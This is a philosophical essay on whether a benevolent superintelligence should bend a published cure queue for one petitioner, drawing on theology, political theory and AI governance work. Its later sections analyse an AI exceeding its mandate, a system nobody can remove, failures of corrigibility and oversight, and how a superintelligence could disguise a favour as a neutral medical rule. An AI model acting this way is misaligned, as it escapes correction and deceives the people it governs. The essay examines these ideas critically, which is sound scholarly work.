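# Should a benevolent superintelligence grant miracles to individuals who ask for them?

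## The question and the ideas it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human or human institution at almost every task. Most writing about such systems is about whether people could make one safe. Suppose they succeed, and a superintelligence governs well under rules that people accept. Should it help someone who begs for something the rules do not give? Theologians have argued for centuries over a version of this question about God. Judges face smaller versions of it when they hear pleas for mercy, as do doctors when they manage waiting lists.

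Suppose a system can cure 1,000 people a day of diseases that no doctor can cure. Many more people are ill, so it uses a published first-come queue, which people have agreed to. A father asks the system to cure his daughter today. She is 40,000th in the queue, so her turn comes on day 40, but she will die in ten days.

### Favours, exceptions and rules

The father's request is a petition, meaning that an individual asks the system to do something for them that its rules do not provide. He is asking for a miracle, though in a weaker sense than the theological one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* defines a miracle as an event that exceeds the productive power of nature, and David Hume required a violation of nature's laws. The girl's cure would violate no law of nature, and it counts as a miracle only because nobody except the system could bring it about. Samuel Clarke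 wrote in 1719 that a miracle serves to prove a doctrine or to attest to the authority of a particular person. The worry about the father's petition is the opposite, that a miracle for one person would weaken authority.

Curing the girl today would be an exception because it departs from a published rule. It would also be a favour if the system withheld the same benefit from others in the same position. If another child, at place 52,000, also has ten days to live and the system would move her up too, the father has won an exception but not a favour. If it would move only his daughter, because he begged and the other parents did not, he has won a favour as well. The system could do the girl a favour without making an exception if it had one spare cure outside the queue and gave it to her for no reason that set her apart.

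A general rule names nobody and applies to everyone who meets its conditions. "First come, first served" is general, and so is "Whoever would die before their turn goes first." "Cure this man's daughter" is not, and a rule drafted so narrowly that only she could satisfy it would be general in form only. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), a paper on what happens when AI agents help to write and interpret law, rules that lack generality, or that people cannot know about, stop being law and become arbitrary power.

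It also matters whether the request affects the outcome. Philosophers of religion usually count a prayer as answered only if God acts partly because of it and would not have acted without it. By that test, the father's petition is answered only if the girl would not have been cured without it. A human official might learn something from the plea, such as how ill the girl is. A system that runs the queue and can cure the incurable presumably has that information already, so if it cures her because he asked, it is rewarding the asking itself.

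### Legitimacy and trust

Legitimacy is the right to govern, and perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the second idea to the sociologist Max Weber, who described legitimacy entirely in terms of what people believe about their rulers. If the public's agreement to the queue gives the system a right to allocate cures, the system has legitimacy in this one matter, but if people merely think so, it has only perceived legitimacy. For example, if the system had won their agreement by understating how many patients would die waiting, people might still believe it had the right to allocate cures when it did not.

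Public trust is people's confidence that an authority will treat them properly. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), which reports on a survey in 33 of the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries, defines trust as a belief that a person or institution will behave as positively as one expects. A woman at place 3,000 on the list has this kind of trust if she expects her cure on day 3. She may be sure of it and still think that no machine should hold the list, so trust and perceived legitimacy need separate names. Trust in human governments is also limited. In the OECD survey, 40% of respondents reported high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% reported little or none.

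The OECD links trust to people's sense that institutions are reliable, responsive and fair, among other things. These qualities conflict in the father's petition, because moving his daughter forward would be responsive to him but unreliable towards the people ahead of her. Public expectations of AI show a similar tension. In the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), which draws on the same survey, 43% of respondents were confident that government agencies using AI would fit services better to individual needs, but only 35% were confident that they would ensure fair and unbiased treatment. These figures are weak evidence about a system that governs, because the question concerned AI as a tool of human agencies.

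Social trust is people's confidence in one another. *Three forms of trust and their association* (Newton and Zmerli, 2011) defines its general form as the belief that most people are trustworthy, including strangers and people unlike oneself. In the queue, social trust is the patients' confidence that those ahead of them got their places honestly. Newton and Zmerli found that people who trust one another also tend to trust political institutions, and concluded that social trust seems necessary but not sufficient for political trust. The overview *Social and Political Trust* calls the relationship modest and says researchers have not fully established which causes which. A favour might therefore reduce patients' trust in the system without reducing their trust in each other, or the reverse.

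### When the question is hard

The father's difficulty comes from the limit of 1,000 cures a day. At 5,000 a day, his daughter's turn would come on day 8, and he would have nothing to ask for. With no limit, the system could cure everyone, and helping one patient would take nothing from the others. The only remaining reasons to hold back would concern people's independence and the stability of their world.

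Theologians have examined those reasons closely, because an omnipotent God has no need to ration help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Petitionary Prayer* sets out several of their attempts to explain why a perfectly good God would wait for people to ask. Eleonore Stump suggests that God might otherwise spoil or overwhelm them. Richard Swinburne's explanation is that people have more responsibility for their own and each other's well-being if some good things come only to those who pray or are prayed for. David Basinger has questioned whether that amounts to using some people as a means to an end.

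These are poor reasons for refusing the father, whatever their merits in theology. They explain why a benevolent power might wait for a request, but he has already made one. A single cure would do little to make the girl dependent, and she would have no independence if she died. The same reasons would be much stronger against a system that finished every task and settled every quarrel as soon as someone wished it.

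As for stability, William Adams observed in 1767 that people can recognise something as extraordinary only against an ordinary course of nature: "A river must flow, before its stream can be interrupted." He was explaining what the word "miracle" presupposes, but stability also has practical value. People take care, make plans and learn from their mistakes because they can anticipate events. They would do much less of this if anyone could have any outcome reversed by asking. Curing everybody of a disease would not have this effect, because it would replace one regularity with a better one, as a vaccine does, and people could plan around it.

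When cures are scarce, treating one person sooner makes others wait. Suppose the queue is full and the system adds the girl to today's 1,000. The person at place 1,000 must now wait until tomorrow. That pushes the person at place 2,000 from day 2 to day 3, and so on until the person at place 39,000 moves from day 39 to day 40 and takes the slot the girl left empty. Thirty-nine people each wait one extra day. If all of them can spare a day, the favour saves her life and does the others very little harm. If one of them cannot, the girl lives but someone who kept to the rules dies instead.

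The harm to other patients also grows as more petitions succeed. If the system set aside 100 of each day's cures for petitioners from the back of the queue, 900 would remain for everyone else, and the patient at place 36,000 would wait until day 40 instead of day 36. Some patients would die in those four days. The father can't tell who they are and has no particular reason to think about them, but the system can identify them and has to take them into account.

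### Benevolence, power and authority

A desperate parent would appeal to the system's benevolence, because it wants what is good for people, and to its power, because it can bring that good about. Neither gives it authority, which is the right to decide. Even a kind and brilliant surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that whoever knows best is entitled to rule. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this point to a superintelligence with a limited role in government, a role that Rost says no established literature addresses directly.

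Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, reaches a similar view from public opinion, using "legitimacy" in Weber's sense. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis, because people also ask what right it has to set the rules. His main evidence is social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public still came to question why a handful of firms should govern what everyone sees. This is good evidence that being useful does not give a system authority, but it is a weaker guide to a system whose motives nobody doubts, since, as Abiri notes, people thought the platforms were too interested in profit to serve the public.

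On Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which Rost draws on, even a ruler who means well and acts kindly makes people unfree by having uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives. If the system can choose whether to cure the girl or leave her to die, and nobody can contest its choice, then on this account her father is unfree even if it cures her.

Rost adds that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled are roughly equal in intelligence, so that citizens can follow the reasons given to them and judge how well they are being governed. That assumption would fail under a superintelligence. A first-come queue partly solves this problem, because it is a crude enough way to share out cures that people far less capable than the system can hold it to account. Anyone can count places and, with a public record of cures, check whether the system called people in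 order, whereas hardly anyone could check a judgement that this girl, out of all the patients with ten days left, deserved to go first.

### Where the question comes from

The theological debate began with cases much like the father's. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (2010) open their discussion of petitionary prayer with several examples, including a request that God remove a tumour from Michael's brain. Healing Michael but not the patient in the next bed would seem unfair, and the philosopher James Keller used that unfairness to argue against believing in such miracles at all. In the seventeenth century, Nicolas Malebranche had already argued that God acts through general laws and does not adjust them to spare individuals.

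Writers on superintelligence came to the subject in the 2000s, at first worrying that a powerful system would misread what people want. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing their mother out of a burning building and having to rule out, clause by clause, unwanted ways of granting the wish, such as blowing the building up. The father's petition assumes that the system understands him perfectly. Yudkowsky later took up that sort of case too, when he asked what rules a benevolent superintelligence should leave people to live by. No AI system holds such authority in December 2026. Albania has included one called Diella in its government, but *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) reports that the court, while leaving the decrees behind the appointment in force, stressed that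 AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers.

There are four main positions on how the system should answer the father. The first is to refuse him, because people consented to a system that keeps to its rules and a favour would undermine that consent. The second is to refuse him because people need predictable rules to plan their lives. The third is to help him, along with anyone else the system can help, because the girl's life matters more than the order of a list. The fourth is to allow an exception only if everyone in the girl's position can have it too.

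Much of the disagreement is about what benevolence and power entitle the system to do. People who would cure the girl think that having the will and the means to save her is reason enough to act. Those who appeal to consent reply that nobody doubted the system's will or means, and that people authorised it to run a queue. The case for predictability depends much less on authority, since random river floods would ruin a farmer's plans even though no one's authority is involved. Those who would extend the exception to everyone accept that the system may revise its rules, but deny that it may choose between two patients in the same situation.

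## The argument that favours would undermine consent to the system's authority

The argument from consent for refusing the father has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system's authority rests on a shared belief that it treats everyone by the same rules.
2. When people learn of a favour, they stop believing this.
3. Losing that shared acceptance would harm everyone more than the favour would help one person.
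4. The system should therefore refuse.

The second premise is empirical, since it predicts how people would react. The third is partly empirical, since it depends on how much people would lose, and partly moral, since it depends on whether many people's losses can outweigh a child's life. The conclusion also assumes the moral claim that the system ought to do whatever causes least harm overall.

The first premise is harder to classify. It is a moral claim if "authority" means legitimacy, but a claim about public opinion if it means only perceived legitimacy. Much of the argument's appeal comes from confusing the two. If the system moved the girl up for an excellent reason that the other patients misunderstood, they would see it as less legitimate, but it would have done nothing to lose its right to govern.

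The political theorist David Beetham connects the two senses of legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that power is legitimate when people's beliefs can justify it, rather than when people believe it is legitimate. If the patients think that nobody should get a cure by begging, a favour conflicts with their beliefs even if they never hear of it, so keeping it secret would not make it legitimate.

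Even as a claim about what people think, the first premise is true of only some authorities. Max Weber thought people accept rulers because of tradition, faith in the ruler, or trust that the ruler's position is legal. A prophet's followers may well believe in him more after he heals one of them, even if he leaves the rest ill. Favours put the system in the example at greater risk of losing support, because people accepted it together with a published queue.

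### What the patients agreed to

The simplest support for the first premise is actual consent. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius measured a ruler's right "by the Extent of the Will of those who conferred it upon him". The patients gave the system the right to run a first-come queue, so on this view it exceeds its authority if it moves the girl up.

The worth of that agreement depends on how freely people gave it. Estlund (2007) points out in *Democratic Authority* that consent extracted by a threat has no moral effect. The system did not cause anyone's illness, so its offer of a place in the queue is not a threat. Still, a patient who refused the offer would have had no alternative.

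If consent is what matters, the system could also ask another patient to swap places with the girl. Suppose one of today's 1,000 patients can safely wait until day 40. If he agreed to swap, she would live, everyone else would keep their place, and the only person to lose anything would have chosen to. The people ahead of her would then have no complaint, but the parents of the child at place 52,000, who also has ten days to live, still would if the system looked for a volunteer only for the girl.

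A very capable system might skip asking the patient and act on a prediction that he would agree. The philosopher John Simmons would object that only people's actual consent can make a particular government legitimate. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) give a different reason for caution in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They argue that AI summaries of what a group wants should help people think but should not bind them, because a group has no single will apart from the procedure used to find it. That worry is weaker for one patient and one definite question, but then the system could easily ask him.

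### Reasons that everyone could accept

The liberal philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when its use follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse, whether or not they actually do. He meant this as a test of basic political arrangements, so it applies more naturally to the rules that give the system its powers than to a decision to cure one person.

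If the system could bring forward anyone whose plea it found moving, the parents of the other child could reasonably reject that rule, because it would give their child a worse chance of living for reasons that have nothing to do with the child. They could accept a rule that put patients first if they would otherwise die before their turn. So could most people who do not know what illness they will get, though patients with slower diseases might want a limit on how long the rule could delay them. On Rawls's view, then, the system owes everyone the same justification, but it does not have to treat them in order of arrival.

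Rawls also thought that institutions could be legitimate and still unjust. A government does not lose the right to collect taxes because one of its tax rules is unfair. By the same reasoning, the system would not lose its right to run the queue because of one unfair cure. It might lose that right if it made a standing practice of favours, because the practice would amount to a rule that people could reasonably reject.

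### Equal treatment that people can see

The philosopher Thomas Christiano comes closest to the first premise. He argues that because people will always disagree about what justice requires, a society must treat them as equals in a way that each of them can see, not just by a standard they may not share. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, calls this principle public equality and derives democracy, liberal rights and an economic minimum from it.

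Christiano also thinks that small violations matter if they are clear. Suppose a legislature bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If every democratic decision carried some moral weight, that weight ought to be greater than one person's vote. Christiano finds this implausible, and concludes that the decision has no authority at all. The favour to the girl looks similar, since it affects few people but the other child's parents can see that the system has valued their child less.

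The comparison with the legislature has limits. Christiano keeps the requirements of public equality few, because a longer list would itself become controversial, and they do not obviously include a place in a queue for cures. The legislature in his example also loses its authority over only that one decision. If the same is true of the system, patients could demand that it reverse the favour, but they would have no reason to reject the queue.

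Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, started from a different problem, which he describes in *The Problem of Authority* as how one person could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. For example, someone who wants to take a safe dose of a drug does better to follow a pharmacist's instruction than to guess, and the instruction then replaces their own judgement about the dose.

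This can justify moving the girl up. If the system adds her to today's list without a volunteer, 39 people each wait one extra day. Assume they can all do so without harm. Each already has a good reason to wait a day to save a child, but none can act on it alone, because they do not know who can safely wait and they do not run the queue. By telling each of them to come a day later, the system helps them act on that reason.

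Raz's test can even justify a favour. Suppose the system does this for the girl because her father begged, and does nothing for the other child. The 39 patients still act on their reasons better than they would have under the unaltered queue, since one child lives instead of none. The test compares following an authority with managing without it, so an authority can pass without doing the best it could. The other child's parents gain nothing from being told to wait, but that was also true before the girl moved. Christiano would forbid this favour because those parents can see that the system did not treat their child as an equal.

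Some philosophers accuse Raz of confusing expertise with authority. *Political Authority and Expertise*, by Fabienne Peter, defends him on this point but adds that sufficiently robust expertise is often lacking on political questions, and that people must then remain accountable to one another. The father's petition involves both kinds of question. The system is an expert on the medical question of how long the girl will live, but knowing more medicine does not help to answer the moral question of whether a father's pleading should count in her favour.

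### Being right and being in charge

Even if the system is right that the girl should go first, Estlund would deny that this entitles it to decide. His argument against the expert/boss fallacy depends on what other people can reasonably doubt. He says that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it would not follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Estlund sets aside crazy or vicious objections, so a patient's objection to the girl's cure would not count if he objected because he despised her race. But someone who doubted that a machine could judge between two children would have to be answered.

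In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best" seems a better answer than "because there are more of us". His reply is stronger for a superintelligence than for the economists he and Estlund were arguing about, since few people would doubt a superintelligence's medical knowledge. Estlund can accept part of this, because he accepts that expertise can justify authority when the claim to expertise is generally acceptable. He could let the system judge how long each child has to live and still deny it the right to choose between them.

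Estlund also explains why people should sometimes obey a decision they know to be wrong. After a proper trial, a jailer must not free a convicted prisoner, even if the jury made a mistake. The system may be in a similar position if it knows the girl should go first but has a duty to follow a list that puts her 40,000th. This is one of the better arguments for refusing the father, because it does not depend on predicting public anger.

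However, a trial gets much of its authority from its tendency to find the truth, and a first-come queue has no similar tendency to find the patients who most need help. It is closer to a coin toss, which Estlund considers fair but too crude to justify political authority. He also says that the duty to obey unjust decisions has limits. His example of an unjust law that still binds people is a tax that leaves the taxpayer able to live a decent life, whereas the girl would be dead by day ten. So his theory gives people a reason to replace the queue with something more sensitive to need, provided that the replacement is also generally acceptable.

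### The kind master

On Pettit's view, the system's power would be a problem even if everyone agreed with its decisions. He calls uncontrolled power over someone's life domination. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper that applies this idea to AI, illustrates it with a master and a slave. If the slave expects his master to step in whenever he does something unwelcome, he will fit his behaviour to the master's wishes. The master then controls him without ever interfering. The slave may live much better under a kind master than a cruel one, but he still depends on the master's goodwill.

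People who depend on goodwill have a reason to try to win it. If the system sometimes cured people because their pleas moved it, patients would try to learn which pleas worked. A mother who thought the queue was badly designed might keep quiet, or even praise the queue, in case her son fell ill. She might do this even if the system cared nothing for praise, because she could not be sure of that.

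If the system refused every petition, people would have less to gain from flattering it. But they would still be dominated, because the system could start granting petitions whenever it chose. On Pettit's account, a system that can save the girl at will and declines has as much power over her father as one that agrees. Pettit's objection therefore applies whether or not the system grants favours, and a policy of refusing them would meet it only if people could hold the system to that policy.

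Pettit thinks a state can coerce people without dominating them if they share control over it equally. If patients could change the rules of the queue, and anyone could appeal to a body that could overrule the system, the father might lose his appeal without being dominated. If he won, his daughter's cure would not be a gift from a master. Abiri proposes something similar for today's AI models. The public would adopt and amend the rules that a model must follow, the rules would come with published reasons, and people affected by a decision would have "a credible second look". Such a body can overrule today's models because people can replace them, but it is much less clear that it could overrule a superintelligence.

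### When people cannot check the reasons

To examine that difficulty, Rost imagines a superintelligence with authority over a limited area. Human institutions may override it and must periodically reauthorise it. He assumes that it tries to do its job. He tries each of six tests on a human institution before applying it to this arrangement.

| Test | What it asks | Human example | Rost's finding for a superintelligence |
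|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can it justify its power to the people it governs? | A risk-scoring program used in criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others demand explanations and impose penalties? | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, who held emergency power for up to six months | Failure that technical progress might fix |
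| Non-domination | Can people contest what it does? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where more local bodies cannot? | National parliaments' power to challenge draft EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can everything else keep working if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

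Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist however people built the system. He thinks independent courts could police the limits of the system's mandate, and several systems checking one another would be safer than one. He sees no comparable remedy for failures of legitimacy or non-domination. Neither Rawls nor Pettit had to ask what justification or control would mean if humans could not understand the ruler's thinking.

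The tests also stop working as separate safeguards. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question and replace its governors, because they can see whether inflation is on target. People likewise need to judge a ruler's performance for themselves to assess its reasons, hold it to account and contest its decisions. If the ruler is far more intelligent than they are, they cannot judge its performance, so they lose all three safeguards at once.

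Rost acknowledges that he may seem to have built this result in, since he took his tests from democratic theories that already require rulers to be understandable. He replies that the tests give varied results for human institutions. But all of those institutions are run by people whom other people can understand. Someone who cares only about good outcomes could still reject his standards, though Rost thinks even that person would need some independent way to measure the outcomes.

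His argument bears on the second premise. Suppose the system moves the girl up for a sound reason that nobody else can follow. To the other patients, this looks exactly like favouritism, because they see that her father begged, that she jumped the queue and that the system has an explanation they cannot test. If favours damage people's acceptance of the system, a justified exception like this will damage it too. The system would then have to refuse some people with excellent reasons for going first, so the consent argument would have worse consequences than it seemed.

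How much an exception undermines consent depends on whether people can check the grounds for it. Doctors who cannot cure the girl's disease may still be able to confirm that she has ten days to live. They could do the same for the child at place 52,000, and people could see from a public record whether the system had moved both children up. But no human could test a claim that curing the girl will do more good over the next century. So exceptions on grounds that human doctors can verify would pose much less risk to the system's authority. Rost similarly proposes confining such a system to areas where people can assess its results.

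He also describes the opposite danger, that people tend to approve afterwards when a crisis pushes a powerful authority beyond its mandate and the authority succeeds. The girl's cure might be popular, in which case the second premise would be false in her case and the system could more easily exceed its mandate the next time.

### No special favours for its makers

The people who built a superintelligence might be best placed to win favours from it. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that they should get none. He proposed that the system begin by working out what humanity as a whole would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. The programmers' wishes would count in that calculation, but no more than anyone else's.

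One of his reasons is that building the system gives the programmers no special moral standing. Another is that they may be mistaken about morality, and people who come later should not have to live with their mistakes. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the system's starting instructions. He imagined al-Qaeda programming a superintelligence, asked what advice he would want its programmers to follow, and concluded that he should follow the same advice.

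He also said that when people advised him on what a superintelligence should do, he would delete their names from the advice before looking at it. That leaves a man who thinks he should own the world with nothing useful to ask for. Under the same rule, the father's "cure my daughter" could become "cure the child of whoever asks", which would leave out children who have nobody to ask for them, or "cure children who would die before their turn", which would help both the girl and the child at place 52,000.

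This is an argument for giving everyone an equal say in the system's basic aims. It does not settle what those aims should be, and humanity's considered wishes might include mercy for desperate parents. Yudkowsky denied that the result would have any moral authority, and said he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He thought the programmers would unavoidably have some influence, since they would have to choose the method for working out what people want. He would let them switch the system off before it took over, but not steer it.

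### A system that nobody can remove

Much of this may seem irrelevant if the system can stay in power whatever people think. Human governments need some acceptance, because people who reject them can disobey, strike or vote them out. If nobody could remove the system, it might lose every patient's approval and still cure 1,000 people the next day, because patients would have nowhere else to go for a cure. In that case the third premise looks false, since the favour saves a life and the loss of acceptance would not stop anyone from being cured.

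Thomas Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, would have seen little wrong with such a ruler. He thought that people who submit to a conqueror create as legitimate a sovereign as people who choose one by agreement, so long as the sovereign protects them. Hobbes was thinking mainly of protection from violence, but this condition still does not support refusing the father, because the queue will not protect his daughter from dying.

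Most later philosophers distinguish holding power from having a right to it. Estlund compares brute power to a knife, which people can use rightly or wrongly. A usurper has no right to rule even if nobody can overthrow him. The system's security therefore shows that it can govern without consent, but doesn't settle whether it has the right to.

That reply is sound, but it does not rescue the third premise. If a favour would cause no disorder and prevent no cures, people lose only the good of living under a ruler with a right to rule. That may be a serious loss, since it leaves them subject to something they never authorised. Yet the argument requires this loss to be worse than the death of a child, and neither Rawls nor Christiano offers a way to compare the two. It also requires the system to lose its whole right to govern over a single favour, whereas their theories more naturally imply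 that only that one decision would lack authority.

Consent to such a ruler may also depend on people being able to withdraw it. John Locke thought that people's consent had to continue as they judged how a government performed, and legal theorists who compare rulers to trustees insist that people must be able to dismiss them. If the patients could never withdraw their agreement to the queue, the system may have lacked the right to govern even before the father made his request, and refusing him would not give it that right. A working means of removing the system might give it that right. Rost thinks a superintelligence might accept one voluntarily, because it would govern better if people trusted it.

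## The argument for general rules that people can plan around

Defenders of predictable rules want a powerful system to be as regular as gravity, whether or not anyone authorised the system. Engineers can build bridges because gravity works the same way every day, even though nobody consented to it.

### Rain on the sea

Malebranche arrived at general laws by asking why, if a good God controls everything, so much rain falls on the sea while crops die of drought. In *A Treatise of Nature and Grace* (1680), he answered that God could have made a better world, but only by governing it in a less worthy way.

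His answer depends on a distinction between general and particular volitions, or acts of will. God acts by a general volition when he follows a law he has already laid down, as when someone feels pain because a pin pricks them. He acts by a particular volition when no law calls for the effect, as when someone feels the same pain although nothing has happened to their body. Malebranche thought God was the only real cause of anything, so God produces the pain in both cases.

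Malebranche also offered a way to tell which kind of volition caused an event. If rain falls on a man's meadow but also on his neighbours' land and into the river, God was probably following a general law, because someone who wanted only to help that man would have no reason to water the river. Patients could reason the same way about the queue. If the system moved up only the girl whose father begged, they would conclude that it meant to help her in particular, but they would suspect a rule if it also moved up the child at place 52,000, whose parents never asked.

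Malebranche wrote that a good craftsman does not use complicated means where simple ones will do, and that God therefore considers how simply he can produce a world as well as how good it would be. Malebranche thought that two laws of motion were enough to form and preserve the earth and all the stars. Steering the rain onto farmland would take many more laws, and the better harvests would not justify them. He also thought that constantly making new decisions was a sign of a limited mind, and that states with a great many laws often had lawmakers who had learned from trouble instead of foreseeing it. On this view, a superintelligence that kept adjusting its queue in response to petitions would only show that it had designed the queue badly.

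Malebranche accepted that God works miracles, suspending a law of nature when a higher standard of justice, which Malebranche called Order, requires it. But this happens rarely, and God does not ordinarily work two miracles where one will do, so people should not ask for them. Malebranche argued that if God were as ready to hold people up as to let them fall, anyone with good intentions could prudently jump out of a window. Sensible farmers plough, sow and watch the seasons because they know God will not change the order of nature for their sake.

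The examples of the window and the farmers support the case for predictable rules because they show how people come to depend on regularity. Most of Malebranche's other reasoning does not apply to the system. He believed that God keeps his laws simple for his own glory and loves his wisdom more than the world he made. A benevolent system has no such reason to value simple rules over a child's life. Malebranche also conceded, as Rutherford explains in *Malebranche's Theodicy* (2000), that God would be unjust if the laws of nature made innocent people suffer. He avoided this conclusion by claiming that nobody has been innocent since Adam sinned. Without that doctrine, his own standard of justice would count against a system that let the girl die to keep its rules simple.

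### Care for individuals

The theologian Antoine Arnauld thought that Malebranche had made God indifferent to particular people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arnauld took him to mean that God cares only about the general features of the world, and objected that providence requires God to intend every detail. Scholars still disagree about whether Arnauld read Malebranche correctly. Some think that Malebranche's God has a separate volition for each event and makes each one conform to a law. Others agree with Arnauld that this God wills only a few laws, which produce the details.

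The queue could be described as 1,000 decisions a day to cure the next person, or as a single decision to run a queue. Either way, the system knows that the girl will die on day ten. Arnauld's objection is therefore harder for a superintelligence to answer than for a human official, who can honestly say that she never thought about this child when she set up the waiting list.

Malebranche replied that God permits such harms without directly willing them. God foresees that a law will lead to a deformed birth but does not choose the law for that reason. This may clear the system of wanting the girl to die, but it does not show that keeping to the queue is right. A surgeon who foresees that a rigid timetable will kill a patient still needs a good reason for the timetable. Malebranche also thought that God specifically wills every good effect of his laws, so the owner of the meadow should thank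 him for the rain, while a farmer whose crops the rain spoils has no complaint. But if the system accepted thanks for each cure, the girl's father could fairly hold it responsible for her death.

Arnauld's view also has a serious problem. According to Rutherford, Arnauld took God's mercy to consist in giving grace, the help people need for salvation, to those God chooses. On this view nobody deserves grace, so those God passes over have no grounds for complaint. In the terms of the queue, Arnauld's God does favours. A system that copied him could cure the girl, leave the other child to die and deny that it had wronged anyone. But a system can care about individuals without doing this, because it could consider both children's lives and treat them alike.

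### A rule for any list of names

A law can be general in form and still allow favours to individuals, as Malebranche's account of biblical miracles shows. He thought that God had performed most of the miracles of the Old Testament without willing each one individually. In his view, God had made a general law giving angels power over the physical world, and manna fell from heaven because an angel wished it. Similarly, the system could adopt a rule that it will cure anyone whom a certain official names. The official could then do as many favours as he liked.

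The gap is wider than this example suggests, as Leibniz showed in *Discourse on Metaphysics*, which he wrote in 1686 partly in answer to Malebranche. If someone jots down points at random on a sheet of paper, he said, there is always a line that obeys a constant rule and passes through all the points in the order the person drew them. The outline of any face also follows some formula. So whatever God had done, he would have been following some general law. Miracles break only what Leibniz called subordinate maxims, the customs of God that people call the nature of things. God can set a custom aside for a stronger reason and still obey the most general law, which has no exceptions.

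The system could use the same trick. Suppose it wants to cure the patients at places 40,000, 61,007 and 75,310 today, and nobody else out of turn. It could publish a rule that the patient at place *n* goes first if

(*n* − 40,000) × (*n* − 61,007) × (*n* − 75,310) = 0.

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so the rule selects exactly those three people. Yet it names nobody and applies to everyone who meets its condition. The system could help any number of favourites by adding a factor for each. Requiring it to act only by general rules would therefore not rule anything out.

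Leibniz saw that a general rule must also be simple. He wrote that when a rule is extremely complex, whatever follows it seems irregular, and that God chose the world with the simplest principles and the richest results. This suggests that we can tell a real rule from a disguised list by whether it gets longer as it covers more cases. A formula that picks out favoured places needs another factor for each one, so it is never shorter than the list it replaces. The rule "Whoever would die before their turn goes first" stays the same length however many patients it helps.

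Malebranche thought that God had given up some of the world's perfection to keep its laws simple. Leibniz disagreed, and held that God's choice of laws had produced the best possible world. He said that showing an architect could have done better is finding fault with his work. The queue is closer to Malebranche's picture, since first come, first served is about the simplest way to share out cures but plainly not the way that saves the most lives.

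Even a fairly short rule can hide a favour to one person from people who know less than the rule's author. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient have more than a million possible combinations. If the facts are independent and each is true of about half the patients, a combination that fits the girl will usually fit nobody else in a queue of 100,000. A superintelligence could present those facts as medical criteria, and hardly anyone would notice that only she met them. So people must also be able to understand why each condition is in the rule. A patient should be able to read the rule and work out roughly when her turn will come.

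### Law that people can know in advance

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller illustrated the value of such rules with a story about a king named Rex. Rex repeals all existing law and decides each dispute as it arises, hoping that general principles will emerge. After hundreds of decisions, neither he nor his subjects can find a pattern. He then writes a code but keeps it secret, and later publishes one that nobody can understand. When he finally produces a usable code, he changes it constantly and ignores it in his judgments. Fuller thought that a ruler who failed completely in even one of these ways would have made no law at all, rather than bad law.

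A superintelligence might answer petitions on a consistent principle that was too complicated for people to see, which would leave them in the position of Rex's subjects. Curing the girl as a favour would also repeat Rex's mistake of publishing one rule and acting on another. Fuller saw law as a reciprocal arrangement in which citizens follow the published rules and the government undertakes to judge them by those rules, and patients who have waited their turn have done their part.

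In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek contrasted a highway code with orders that tell people where to go. He argued that if a government announces its rules beforehand and sticks to them, people can foresee how it will use its power and make their own plans. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he compared good laws to laws of nature, because people can treat both as fixed and use them for their own purposes.

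Hayek thought that having everyone follow the same rule often matters more than which rule it is. His example was driving on the left or the right, and he concluded that such a rule should apply even where the result seems unjust. The example makes his conclusion look easier to accept than it is, because drivers are no worse off if their country picks the left, while the girl will die if the system uses a first-come queue.

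He also thought that lawmakers can be impartial partly because they do not know whom their rules will help, so a state that could foresee everything could hardly do anything and remain impartial. This problem would be acute for a superintelligence, which would know which patients a rule for the queue would save before proposing it. If it defined an urgent case as someone with ten days to live instead of nine, it would know that the extra day had saved the girl. It could reduce this problem by giving reasons for the limit that would hold no matter who benefited, or by letting people choose the limit before they knew who would qualify.

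Fuller did not think fixed rules suited every public task. A judge applies known principles to the facts they make relevant, but Fuller argued that someone who shares out economic resources has to consider every relevant circumstance and be free to change course. His case for general rules is therefore weaker for the queue, which shares out a scarce resource, than for a criminal code.

### Help that leaves people in charge

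Yudkowsky applies the idea of predictable law to superintelligence in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He begins with precedent, the principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. He once thought it absurd, because engineers treat old designs only as suggestions. He changed his mind when he learned the usual rationale, that people can make contracts and choose how to behave only if they can predict what courts will do. On this view, judges are there to provide a stable environment in which people can improve their own lives, not to make the world perfect.

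One commenter on the essay added that precedent makes judges more careful. A judge whose decision will bind later judges has a reason to look for a good rule instead of siding with the more sympathetic party. The father's plea would move almost anyone, so a judge hearing his case might need that discipline.

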